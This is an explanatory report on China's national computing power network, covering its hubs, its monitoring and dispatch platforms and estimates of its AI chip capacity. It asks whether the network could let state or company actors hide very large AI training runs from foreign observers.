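# China's National Computing Network and Whether It Could Hide Large AI Training Runs

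## What is China's national computing network, and what would hiding a training run mean?

China's national computing network is a state programme to connect data centres across the country with fast fibre links and shared software, so that a user in one province can run work on machines in another. Its official name is the "national integrated computing power network" (全国一体化算力网). It grew out of East Data, West Computing, a construction project that the government launched in February 2022 to shift data processing from the crowded coast to the cheaper interior. The network includes ordinary cloud servers, scientific supercomputers and many of the specialised chips that companies use to train AI. Those chips give foreign governments and researchers a reason to watch it, because a state that can direct work across a whole country's data centres might be able to keep outsiders from detecting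 the training of a very large AI model.

The network's buildings and cables are further along than the arrangements for using them as one system, and how far the state can direct the computing work is not yet settled. Zhang Huawei, a product manager for China Mobile's dispatch platform, told People's Daily (2026) that the industry had yet to work out how to dispatch computing power, whether a single body should do it, and how to divide the gains.

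### From East Data, West Computing to a national network

The idea of a national computing network predates the current race to train large models. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces it to a March 2020 paper from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central economic planning body, and to a pilot that September in Lanzhou, in the north-western province of Gansu. In December 2020 the NDRC and three other central departments issued guidelines for a national system of "big data centres". China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* lists the other three as the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Energy Administration. *Norms to spur big data collaborations* (Ouyang, 2020) reported that the guidelines provided for national hubs in areas such as Beijing and the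 Yangtze River Delta, and for a balance between eastern and western data centres by 2025.

Some accounts, such as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities*, date the first outline later, to May 2021, when the same four bodies issued a detailed implementation plan for the hubs. That plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, named eight regions as hubs and allowed each a small number of clusters, designated areas where companies would build large data centres. A hub that crossed provincial borders could start with at most two clusters, and a hub inside one province with one. The ten resulting clusters appear on Hanso's map as follows.

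| Hub | Clusters | Role in the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serve dense local demand |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Serve dense local demand |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Serve dense local demand |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Serve dense local demand |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Take work that can wait, from the whole country |
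| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Take work that can wait, from the whole country |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Take work that can wait, from the whole country |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Take work that can wait, from the whole country |

The planners grouped Chengdu-Chongqing with the coastal hubs because it has so many users, although it lies well inland and China Briefing counts it among five western hubs. The other four inland hubs were to specialise in what the plan calls non-real-time computing: background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. The planners also wanted better dispatch of computing power between regions, so they aimed from the start to pool machines as well as build them.

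On 17 February 2022 the government formally launched the project, with all eight hubs and ten clusters approved. Sun Wei, an NDRC official quoted at the launch in China Daily's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022), made the economic case for it, saying that most data centres were in the east, where land and energy were running short, while the west had plenty of both, especially renewable energy. In 2021, according to figures that the Council on Foreign Relations took from the Chinese outlet PingWest, land in Ningxia was almost twelve times cheaper than in Beijing and electricity 1.5 times cheaper. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar case for Inner Mongolia, citing green power at about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, a climate cold enough to cool machines naturally for nearly ten months a year, and a network delay to Beijing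 of no more than 5 milliseconds.

There was an obvious objection, which the Council on Foreign Relations raised in the project's first year. Technology companies would rather process data near their customers, and most of the customers live near the coast. Giving the west the work that can wait was the planners' answer, and it bears directly on AI. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national standards group on data infrastructure, compared the network to a motorway in his remarks to People's Daily: remote surgery needs the emergency lane, while the training of large models can queue with film rendering. Nobody sits waiting for a reply from a model that is still in training, so the distance between the user and the machine hardly matters. On that reasoning the cheap western hubs are a natural place for training. (The delay between the chips that share one training run is a separate and much harder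 constraint.)

Hanso credits the National Data Administration, which China set up in October 2023, with much of the coordination that the NDRC and its partners had begun. Its director, Liu Liehong, argued in the South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network* that a unified system would make better use of resources and cut costs. He also warned that concentrating so much computing carries risks such as regional network failures and power cuts. Companies build most of the network under state planning and coordination, and Hanso names the three state-owned telecom operators, Huawei and ByteDance's Chinese arm Douyin among the largest investors.

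In December 2023, five authorities, including the new administration and the NDRC, issued the plan that turned a building programme into a network. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that the plan's main target was for the hubs to account for more than 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025. A 2024 plan on energy use in data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, repeated the target and tightened the siting policy by giving the hub clusters priority for new large data centres. By official count, the policy has worked. People's Daily reported that at the end of March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's intelligent computing, the official category for capacity built on AI chips.

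The programme became a still higher political priority this year. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) includes the national network among its infrastructure goals. On 28 April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, listed computing as one of six networks to build up, alongside water, the power grid, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. The NDRC expects investment in the six to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026, according to *关键落子 筑牢高质量发展“压舱石”* (2026), though that sum includes spending on reservoirs and sewers. In May the data regulator issued a work plan to speed up construction, according to *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (Cheng, 2026). By September Xinhua was describing an "8+10+3" layout, which adds three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply to the original eight hubs and ten clusters. Hanso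 cites official milestones of pilot tests by 2026, coverage of large and medium-sized cities by 2028 and completion of the main data infrastructure by 2029.

The stated motives for the network are consistently economic. 王 (2026), in *六张网”何以成扩大内需发力点？*, collected Chinese economists' arguments for the six networks, which concern growth, jobs and weak spots in infrastructure. The design also took shape in 2020 and 2021, before the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone designed the network to conceal AI training, though the finished system might still make that possible.

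A list of the ten clusters is a good guide to where most of the AI chips are, but anyone using it to count data centres from abroad would miss some. Xinjiang and Tibet were not among the eight hubs, yet Hanso found numerous reports of affiliated projects in both. In Xinjiang, the Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, towns and companies there, was responsible for 37 data centres in 2025 and had ten more under construction.

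### Measuring a training run

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of accelerators process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers).

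Chinese officials usually give the speed of a data centre in EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. This is easy to confuse with FLOP, which measures the total amount of calculation a model took. A glossary on the Beijing city government's website, *名词解释*, equates one EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or two million ordinary laptops.

A figure in EFLOPS means little without the numerical precision. Computers can store each number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits (written FP64, FP32 and so on), and the same chip does more calculations per second when the numbers are shorter. Hanso notes that 16-bit arithmetic is less exact but well suited to AI, while 64-bit arithmetic is rare in AI and used mostly for scientific work. Official Chinese figures do not always distinguish between these precisions. In Hanso's table of progress by region, Zhangjiakou had reached 22.8 EFLOPS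 at FP32, Ningxia 31 EFLOPS at FP16, and Shaoguan 50.6 EFLOPS at no stated precision, so the three figures can't be ranked or added together.

The usual way around this is to convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. An H100 can perform about 0.989 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so one EFLOPS at FP16 equals roughly 1,000 H100s, and Ningxia's 31 EFLOPS equals about 31,000. The count also depends on the precision used for the conversion. The data note *Largest AI Data Center* converts at 8 bits, where the H100's peak speed is twice as high. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no faster 8-bit mode therefore counts as one H100-equivalent at 16 bits but only half of one at 8 bits.

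With these units it is possible to say roughly what an observer would be looking for. Take a training run of 10^27 FLOP that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. Suppose also that the chips average 40% of their peak speed, since accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Each H100 then contributes about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP over the whole period, and the number of chips is:

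10^27 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 293,000 H100s

We call this illustrative example the reference run. No developer has announced a run with exactly these numbers. It needs about 289 EFLOPS of peak 16-bit capacity. That would be about 13% of the 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing that Xinhua reported for all of China in June 2026, if that total also refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

The number of chips needed depends a good deal on the assumptions. At 30% of peak speed, the same run would need about 390,000 chips. At the original speed, but over nine months instead of 100 days, it would need about 108,000. Nine months is close to the practical limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, has argued that longer runs make little economic sense. An observer who rules out a single site with 293,000 H100-equivalents has therefore ruled out finishing a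 10^27 FLOP run at one site in about 100 days, but has not ruled out the run altogether.

The reference run is about twice the size of the largest known training run, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a summary dating from July 2026 or earlier. That run was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. An American company could plausibly have already passed 10^27 FLOP without publishing enough for anyone to show it. Runs a tenth of that size are becoming common. The first model that Epoch estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

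There seems to be no comparable public estimate for China's largest run of 2026. Chinese developers often disclose too little for a direct calculation, so when Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it relied on test results. It looked through Chinese leaderboards for models that scored higher than ones known to fall just short of the threshold, such as the Chinese model Yi Lightning, and then estimated the computing used to train them. This method can find a model after its release, but not a run still in progress or a model that its developer keeps private. It could also overestimate the computing behind a model that reaches high scores with less. The reference run is therefore somewhere near the American frontier of 2026, and it is not publicly known whether anyone in China has attempted a run of that size.

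### A hidden site or a hidden use

A training run can be hidden in two ways. It can take place at a hidden site, which is a data centre whose existence or size foreign observers do not know. It can also be a hidden use of a data centre they do know about, if they cannot tell what workload is running there.

Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the difference between a hidden site and a hidden use. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to the study's summary in *Our latest work*. The site is clearly not hidden, but the estimate covers the chips' capacity, not how they were being used. The same chips could spend a month training one large model, training fifty small ones, or answering questions from millions of users. If they were training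 a large model, that would be a hidden use, and a better estimate of the data centre's size would not reveal it.

The two can overlap. Observers may know about a building but badly understimate how many accelerators it holds, in which case part of the site's capacity is hidden. A developer might also divide one run among several known data centres. Each would handle only a fraction of the run, so none would need to look large enough for all of it. This is the case where a national network could make a real difference, because it is meant to let separate sites serve one customer. That depends on whether training works at all when it is split between distant sites.

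Whether a run is hidden also depends on who is looking. Chinese authorities are building a monitoring and dispatch platform to record how much computing capacity exists and how busy it is. A trial version at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen already covers about 72% of the country's intelligent computing, according to People's Daily. Officials in Beijing may soon have a fairly good picture of activity that foreigners can only infer.

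The foreigners are either governments or open-source researchers. Governments, above all that of the United States, have intelligence services and keep most of what they learn secret. Open-source researchers, at organisations such as Epoch AI, use satellite images, company announcements and planning documents, and publish their reasoning so that others can check it. Public knowledge of Chinese data centres comes mostly from these researchers, and governments may know more.

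Export controls are one reason to look for hidden computing. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the plan is China's first since the United States and its partners began restricting the country's access to advanced semiconductors. To judge whether the restrictions work, officials need to know how many accelerators China has, who made them, and where they are. They would therefore worry mainly about hidden sites, and less about what the chips are running.

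Assessing the military implications requires knowing both how much computing capacity China has and how it is used. ICDS (2025), the Estonian defence institute that published Hanso's analysis, lists the development of AI for the Chinese armed forces among the likely consequences of the building programme, along with a narrower gap in computing power between China and the United States. Total capacity sets a rough limit on what the armed forces could train, but it doesn't show what they are training. A data centre that rents machines to banks and game studios could rent them to a military laboratory without any outwardly visible change.

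Governments may also some day agree to limit the size of training runs or to pause them. Hidden use would then become the central problem, because a state breaking the agreement might have the same data centers as one complying with it. Before signing, governments would want to know whether they could detect a violation, so the question has some urgency even though no limit exists.

No international agreement known to be in force currently obliges a state or a company to announce a training run, so keeping one secret breaks no international rule. Secrecy is also not unique to China, since the figure for Grok 4 is an outside estimate too. An undisclosed run in Guizhou or Ningxia might reflect a military programme, a wish to hide where its chips came from, or a company's ordinary reluctance to tell competitors what it is building.

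## How does the network pool computing power, and who decides what runs on it?

The network pools computing power mainly by recording which machines exist and helping their owners rent them out. Normally, the owner of a data centre or the customer renting its chips decides what runs there. Central control is mostly a goal. In June 2026, engineers at Pengcheng Laboratory were still developing a control centre to schedule large jobs across the whole network. However, the state owns some of the biggest operators and can requisition private equipment in an emergency, so it doesn't need the control centre to gain access to chips.

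### One job, from request to bill

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai wants to rent 500 accelerators for two weeks to adapt an existing model. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026) describes the intended path of such a job. It is the construction plan for a system of regional exchanges that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees.

A data-centre owner registers its machines with a regional service centre, which gives them a unique identifier and files that identifier with a national exchange. Under MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for connecting computing resources, the identifier encodes the machines' owner, industry, location, type and specification. Companies that resell or dispatch other people's computing power must also register.

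The start-up then submits its request to the service centre, whose software looks up the available machines and the network routes to them. Zhang Huawei, the China Mobile product manager, says in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) that a scheduler should place tasks according to urgency, budget and chip requirements. For two weeks of training, it might choose a site in Inner Mongolia for its lower price, provided the site has chips that can run the start-up's code.

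Some of this matching already works on a regional scale. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province has 27 city-level data centres and 42 smaller computing nodes, some still under construction. It combines them with idle machines from other owners and uses a scheduler to assign the work. Wang and Wu also describe a hospital in the province where an AI system gives a first reading of a CT scan in under ten seconds, but that is too small a job to show much about whether hundreds of chips could be reserved for weeks. MIIT's action plan set targets of matching supply and demand across different owners, chip designs and regions by 2026, and of having a network that finds available machines in real time by 2028.

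Next the start-up has to move its data to the chosen site. Telecom operators already sell expensive dedicated lines for this. Hanso gives a price of about 160,000 yuan a month for a line that carries one gigabit per second. At that speed, 100 terabytes would take more than nine days to arrive.

The job then runs on the owner's machines, while the reseller or dispatcher is responsible for making sure it gets done. The best evidence of dispatch between sites comes from scientific computing. The National Supercomputing Internet, a platform that links more than 30 major computing centres, supplied about ten billion core-hours in 2024, according to Huanqiu. A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour, a unit more common in conventional scientific work than in AI. Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research centre for high-performance computers, told the outlet that the average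 user uses about three centres at once. This is real pooling, but running separate jobs at three centres is different from spreading one job across all three.

Some billing follows ordinary cloud practice, and some is experimental. MIIT's action plan encouraged commercial trials of charging by the "card-hour", meaning one accelerator for one hour. The start-up's job would use 168,000 card-hours. Customers who use a finished model instead of renting chips can pay by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that industry experts expect services such as token billing and computing-power scheduling to produce new platform companies.

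The logs matter most to the question of what Chinese officials can see. The coastal city of Xiamen has published an unusually concrete example, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the technical specification for reporting to its dispatch platform. Each day, a data centre is supposed to send the brand and model of every accelerator, the name and registration number of every customer, and the amount of computing each customer used, split between Nvidia and Chinese chips. It is also supposed to send 24 hourly readings of each customer's chip, memory and network use. Contracts go to the platform separately, and the specification provides codes for the intended application.

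None of the daily fields identifies the program that is running, but an official who saw one customer keep thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks could reasonably guess that the customer was training a model. Xiamen is only one city, and its specification doesn't prove that the city's data centres comply, let alone that Beijing receives the same detail. The regional exchanges are meant to pass monitoring data up to the national one, but the construction plan is much vaguer than Xiamen's specification about what the data include.

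### From counting machines to commanding them

Official announcements about "pooling" and "dispatch" can refer to four rather different activities:

- **Counting** capacity means knowing which machines exist and where.
- **Monitoring** means knowing how busy they are.
- **Brokering** means bringing buyers and sellers together, with either side free to refuse.
- **Commanding** means being able to start, stop or move work on the machines without asking their owner each time.

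A state agency with enough money could arrange a large training run through a broker, but every owner of the machines involved would have to agree. If the agency had command over the machines, it could skip those negotiations. Most known platforms fall well short of that level of control.

| Platform | Who is responsible | Level reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and dispatch test platform, Pengcheng Laboratory | National Data Administration and the NDRC | Monitoring, with dispatch on trial |
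| China Computing Power Platform, the national service platform and marketplace | MIIT | Brokering, with some monitoring |
| 17 regional interconnection nodes | Local companies, under MIIT and its provincial offices | Approved; designed for monitoring and brokering |
| Telecom operators' schedulers | China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom | Command of their own machines, brokering for other people's |

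The platform at Pengcheng Laboratory matters most for central oversight. Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on the computing network, described its monitoring system to Wang and Wu as the network's "eyes". It covers the ten clusters and some machines outside the hubs. CGTN (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, it had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing. Both figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, and one PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS.

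Coverage has since fallen to about 59%, from 72% four months earlier. By the end of July the platform monitored 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million PFLOPS, according to a National Data Administration official quoted in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026). Over those four months, the country added about 570,000 PFLOPS, but the monitored total grew by only 80,000. New data centres may take a while to connect, and some owners may also be reluctant to report to Beijing. The published totals don't show which explanation applies.

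In July, the platform monitored computing power equivalent to nearly 1.5 million H100 chips and left the equivalent of about another million unmonitored. The unmonitored part alone has about three and a half times the peak speed needed for the reference run. The Chinese state can still learn about unmonitored data centres from building approvals, energy inspections and local platforms, but Beijing's main tool for monitoring the network would currently miss a lot of activity.

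Dispatch is at an earlier stage. More than 20 dispatch operators joined the test platform in August 2026, according to TMTPost's *全国一体化算力网加快构建，20余家算力调度主体入驻*. This suggests that the National Data Administration intends, at least for now, to work through existing schedulers instead of sending jobs directly to thousands of data centres. The control centre at Pengcheng is more ambitious. Yu Yue, a researcher there, said it would let any kind of computing task run seamlessly across the network, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026). The centre would come close to commanding the network if it worked as Yu described and if owners gave it the necessary access, but neither is settled yet.

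MIIT's China Computing Power Platform is a separate system that already works as a marketplace. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that it had just over 1,000 enterprise users and connections to ten provincial platforms. It had grown to more than 10,000 users by September 2026, and Xinhua counted over 200 service providers and 2,000 computing products on it. Users can register without buying anything, so these numbers show that the marketplace exists and attracts interest, but not how much computing power is traded there.

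The same month, MIIT announced that China had achieved integrated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This seems inconsistent with the 59% at Pengcheng. MIIT most likely meant its own platform, and used "nationwide" to describe the platform's geographical reach more than the share of machines it covers. In People's Daily Online's *中国、演算能力の統合管理・監視を実現* (2026), He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works on the platform, described connecting the platforms of all 31 provincial-level regions as still in progress.

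The 17 regional nodes are MIIT's attempt to give this market a common structure. The ministry calls the design "1+M+N": one national node, several regional ones and others for particular industries. Guizhou will have one of the 17. The local branches of the three state telecom operators and the provincial grid company will run it jointly, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026), but had not yet built it as of September 2026. Companies build the parts of a node that serve the market, such as the system for finding machines, while the provincial communications administrations, MIIT's local regulators, build the identifier and monitoring systems. An outside buyer would therefore deal with a company while a regulator would hold the records.

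The telecom operators come closest to controlling what runs on the network because they own many of the machines on which their schedulers place work. Daily News' *China Selects 17 Regions for National Computing Power Interconnectivity Nodes* reports that China Telecom's scheduler, Xirang, connects more than 118 EFLOPS, but it cites no source and omits the numerical precision and the share that China Telecom owns. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, Xirang could reach about 40% of the peak speed that the reference run needs. Local brokers are much smaller. The platform of INESA, a technology company, had connected 15 providers with over 18 EFLOPS by the summer of 2025, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). Companies could negotiate for that capacity,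 but INESA did not have it at its own disposal.

There are thus two official systems, one under the NDRC and the National Data Administration and the other under MIIT, and the division continues at city level. In June 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration jointly issued *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), which invited computing companies to become partners. The notice covered two platforms, one for monitoring and dispatch and one for interconnection, each with its own enquiry number.

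### Can Beijing take over private accelerators?

The network's published rules include no power to requisition machines. On 18 June 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play a decisive role in building the network, while the commission would coordinate and give guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). MIIT's action plan also describes the work as market-led and government-promoted. It calls for rules on how owners join and leave the network with their machines, and contains no provision for requisitioning them.

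The action plan also covers only what it calls public computing resources. The term seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, as in a public cloud, whoever owns it. If so, the plan would not cover a cluster that a company such as ByteDance keeps entirely for its own models. This exclusion matters because a developer attempting something like the reference run would probably want to use its own machines.

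Under Shanghai's invitation to partners, owners of computing power apply voluntarily and normally join for at least a year. They promise to connect to the city's platform, report the type and scale of their resources and provide a stable service. In return, the city helps them find customers and may offer money or favourable policies. The platform can include their machines in dispatch, but the invitation doesn't give officials a right to displace paying customers or choose the owners' workloads. Individual contracts might give officials more control.

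Apart from the network's own rules, Chinese law allows the state to take over private equipment. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, once the state has ordered a mobilisation and its reserves fall short, governments at county level and above may requisition civilian facilities, equipment and premises. Owners must comply, and the government must later return the property and compensate them for direct losses. The Emergency Response Law gives governments a similar power over equipment and facilities during disasters and other emergencies. Neither law mentions AI chips, but "equipment" is broad enough to include them. There seems to be no public case of an authority using either law to seize AI chips, and a peacetime programme to train a model would be hard to justify under either.

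Requisitioning machines would be a clumsy way to carry out a training run, and for most purposes the state has easier options. Officials would need the owner's engineers to keep the machines working for months, and they would have to turn away existing customers.

The central government's most direct way to obtain computing power on the network is through ownership. It controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom and appoints their leaders, so it can ask them to reserve machines without invoking an emergency. The three operators are also among the largest investors in the network, so this gives Beijing access to substantial capacity. Ownership doesn't give it access to the chips of private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, although a company that depends on official goodwill might find a request hard to refuse.

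Public money can also influence private owners. Hohhot, the city where the Horinger cluster is located, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in "computing vouchers" (廉, 2026). Such sums can affect where companies build and which customers they attract, but they are far too small to buy control over what a large cluster runs.

Officials can also decide which data centres get built. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) had experts review proposed data centres and published a list of those that met its guidelines, with the number of racks and electrical capacity of each. Regulators also inspect energy use once the machines are running. The city's inspections this year, announced in Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), include computing facilities with 800 or more standard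 racks. A company that annoyed the government could face trouble with its next building or its power use. This gives officials leverage over the company, but they would still need its cooperation to run anything on its chips.

The NDRC's statement about market forces is therefore believable as a description of how the network allocates everyday work, but it is a weaker guide to what the state would do if it badly wanted a particular AI model. Chinese leaders have described the market's role as "decisive" since 2013 while continuing to direct industries they consider strategic.

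### Why the pool is still in pieces

The machines are not interchangeable, which would be a problem even for a determined government. Programs for Nvidia chips normally rely on CUDA, Nvidia's own software, while Huawei's Ascend chips need different software. Engineers can convert a program from one to the other, but they then have to test it again and often rewrite the parts that determine its speed. If a scheduler finds 500 free Ascend chips, a customer whose code runs only on Nvidia chips cannot use them.

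According to findings from May 2025, a lack of national technical guidance was an obstacle to a unified scheduling system. Hanso attributes the findings to the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, an industry body, but the Chinese name in the footnote is that of the city government's economy and information technology bureau. Data centres in western China often could not match their resources to what eastern customers needed, and some tasks could not run at all. Many applications had no version that worked with the local software. Hanso suggests that some sites ran different operating systems, and that some tasks written for AI chips may have gone to data centres with only general-purpose processors.

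MIIT published its action plan later that month. *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), an explanation of the plan by MIIT's information and communications department, lists much the same problems: low utilisation, the difficulty of making different chips in different places work together, and a mismatch between supply and demand.

Both sides of the bureaucracy have since set standards. By June 2026 TC609, a national committee on data standards, had released nine technical documents. Zhang Xianghong, of its data infrastructure group, told Wang and Wu that they largely established the framework for computing networks and that the committee would keep refining them. MIIT requires its nodes to share the same identifier system, technical standards and trading rules, according to *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), Shanghai's call for applications to build nodes for particular industries.

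These standards should make machines much easier to find, compare and rent, but they do less to make the same program run on all of them. That requires a separate library of basic AI operations for each type of chip and a layer of software that hides the differences from the user. *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, an official list of research tasks, still includes a system for managing mixed chips across different sites as something to develop, and sets 2026 as the target year for its related projects. In August 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) still described "computing silos" with scattered resources and differing standards. Much of the guidance that was missing in early 2025 now exists, but there is little public evidence yet that it has solved the problem.

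Local interests also discourage pooling. A city that has subsidised a data centre wants it to attract business and support local companies, and gains little when its customers rent machines in another province. Shanghai's partner scheme is open only to organisations established in the city, and its suppliers commit to serving users there. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, now rewards data-centre builders only once they have found clients and installed the equipment, according to Hanso. China has had many empty data-centre buildings, so this policy is sensible, but it gives Zhongwei another reason to compete with other hubs for the same customers.

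The owners have their own reasons to be cautious about joining. A company that connects its machines may have to tell officials who its customers are and how many Nvidia chips it has, and may get only modest extra business in return. Large technology companies that can fill their clusters with their own work have the least to gain. They also hold some of the capacity best suited to a very large training run, so the chips that would matter most for the reference run may be among the last to join the pool.

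## How much AI computing power does the network hold?

At the end of June 2026, China had AI computing power equal, on paper, to about 2.2 million H100s. The number comes from an official national total, so it includes many machines that the network's platforms do not yet cover. Independent researchers who counted chips without relying on Chinese statistics mostly reached similar totals, so the official number is a fairly believable measure of how much hardware China has. It is a poorer guide to how large a model anyone there could train, because it adds excellent chips to weak ones.

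### The official totals

Chinese agencies have published several totals since early 2025, on different bases and often without the numerical precision.

| Date | EFLOPS | Precision | Scope | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for 2025 | 300 | FP32 | All computing, whole country | Central government |
| Early 2025 | 215.5 | Unstated | All computing in the eight hubs, 80.8% of it intelligent | National Data Administration |
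| Early 2025 | 748 | Unstated | Intelligent computing, whole country | MIIT |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Unstated | Intelligent computing, whole country | National Data Administration |
| End of March 2026 | 1,880 | FP16 | Intelligent computing, whole country, over 80% of it in the hubs | Digital China Summit |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | Unstated | Intelligent computing, whole country | MIIT |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | Unstated | Intelligent computing, whole country | MIIT |

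The 215.5 EFLOPS figure covers eight regions and includes ordinary servers, while the 2,185 EFLOPS figure from fifteen months later covers the whole country and only AI chips. The difference between them therefore can't be read as tenfold growth.

The early 2025 figures for the hubs and the country probably also use different precisions, though both appear in the same People's Posts and Telecommunications News article. The intelligent part of the hubs' total was about 174 EFLOPS, or 23% of the national 748. A year later, the hubs held at least 1,504 of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS, according to official data reported by CGTN. If all four numbers were measured the same way, the hubs gained at least 1,330 EFLOPS while the country gained 1,132, so capacity outside the hubs shrank by at least a third during a building boom. More likely, the National Data Administration measured the hubs' early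 2025 capacity in FP32, at which the same chips score much lower, or counted only some of the machines.

The ratio of FP16 to FP32 performance varies by chip. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion FP16 operations per second on its matrix units and 19.5 trillion FP32 operations per second on its ordinary ones, a ratio of 16. Converting a national total from one precision to the other therefore requires knowing which chips are in it.

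MIIT may even have mixed precisions within a single statistic. It described the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of China's total computing power, which implies a total of about 2,100 EFLOPS. According to Hanso, the government's 2025 target for all computing was 300 EFLOPS at FP32. China is unlikely to have reached seven times that target by March. The ministry probably calculated the 35% in FP32 and reported the 748 EFLOPS in FP16.

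MIIT's figures for intelligent computing are at least consistent with one another. China Daily reported annual growth of 177% for June 2026, which implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, slightly above the 748 EFLOPS of March 2025. Meeting the 2030 target would require growth of only about 40% a year from June 2026. Either the planners expect growth to slow sharply or they have chosen a target they are confident of beating.

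### From EFLOPS to H100s

At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the June total converts to:

2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15) ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

This assumes MIIT's figure refers to FP16. It very likely does, since it falls between the 1,880 EFLOPS for March, which was explicitly FP16, and the National Data Administration's 2,450 for July. If MIIT counted 8-bit operations instead, the total would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the reference run would take 27% of it rather than 13%.

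### Counting the chips from outside

Counting chips is one way to check the total without relying on Chinese statistics. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, lists the chips that Chinese organisations had bought legally, smuggled, designed at home or rented abroad, and converts each chip model to H100-equivalents.

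| Origin of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The count of legal imports is the most reliable part of the estimate because it comes from company filings and sales data. For smuggled and rented chips, Zakaria ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. This shows how much the estimate could vary, but it can't correct a bad guess about the inputs.

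Chips in Malaysian data centres are not part of China's network, so only the first three rows, which sum to about 1.8 million, can be compared with the official total. The official figure converts to 1.6 million for the end of 2025 and 1.9 million for March 2026. The 2025 figure comes from a government speech that one of Zakaria's readers linked to. Zakaria converted at 8 bits rather than 16, but this makes little difference to the Nvidia chips in his count, because most of them, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits. The totals match about as closely as one could hope, given the error ranges.

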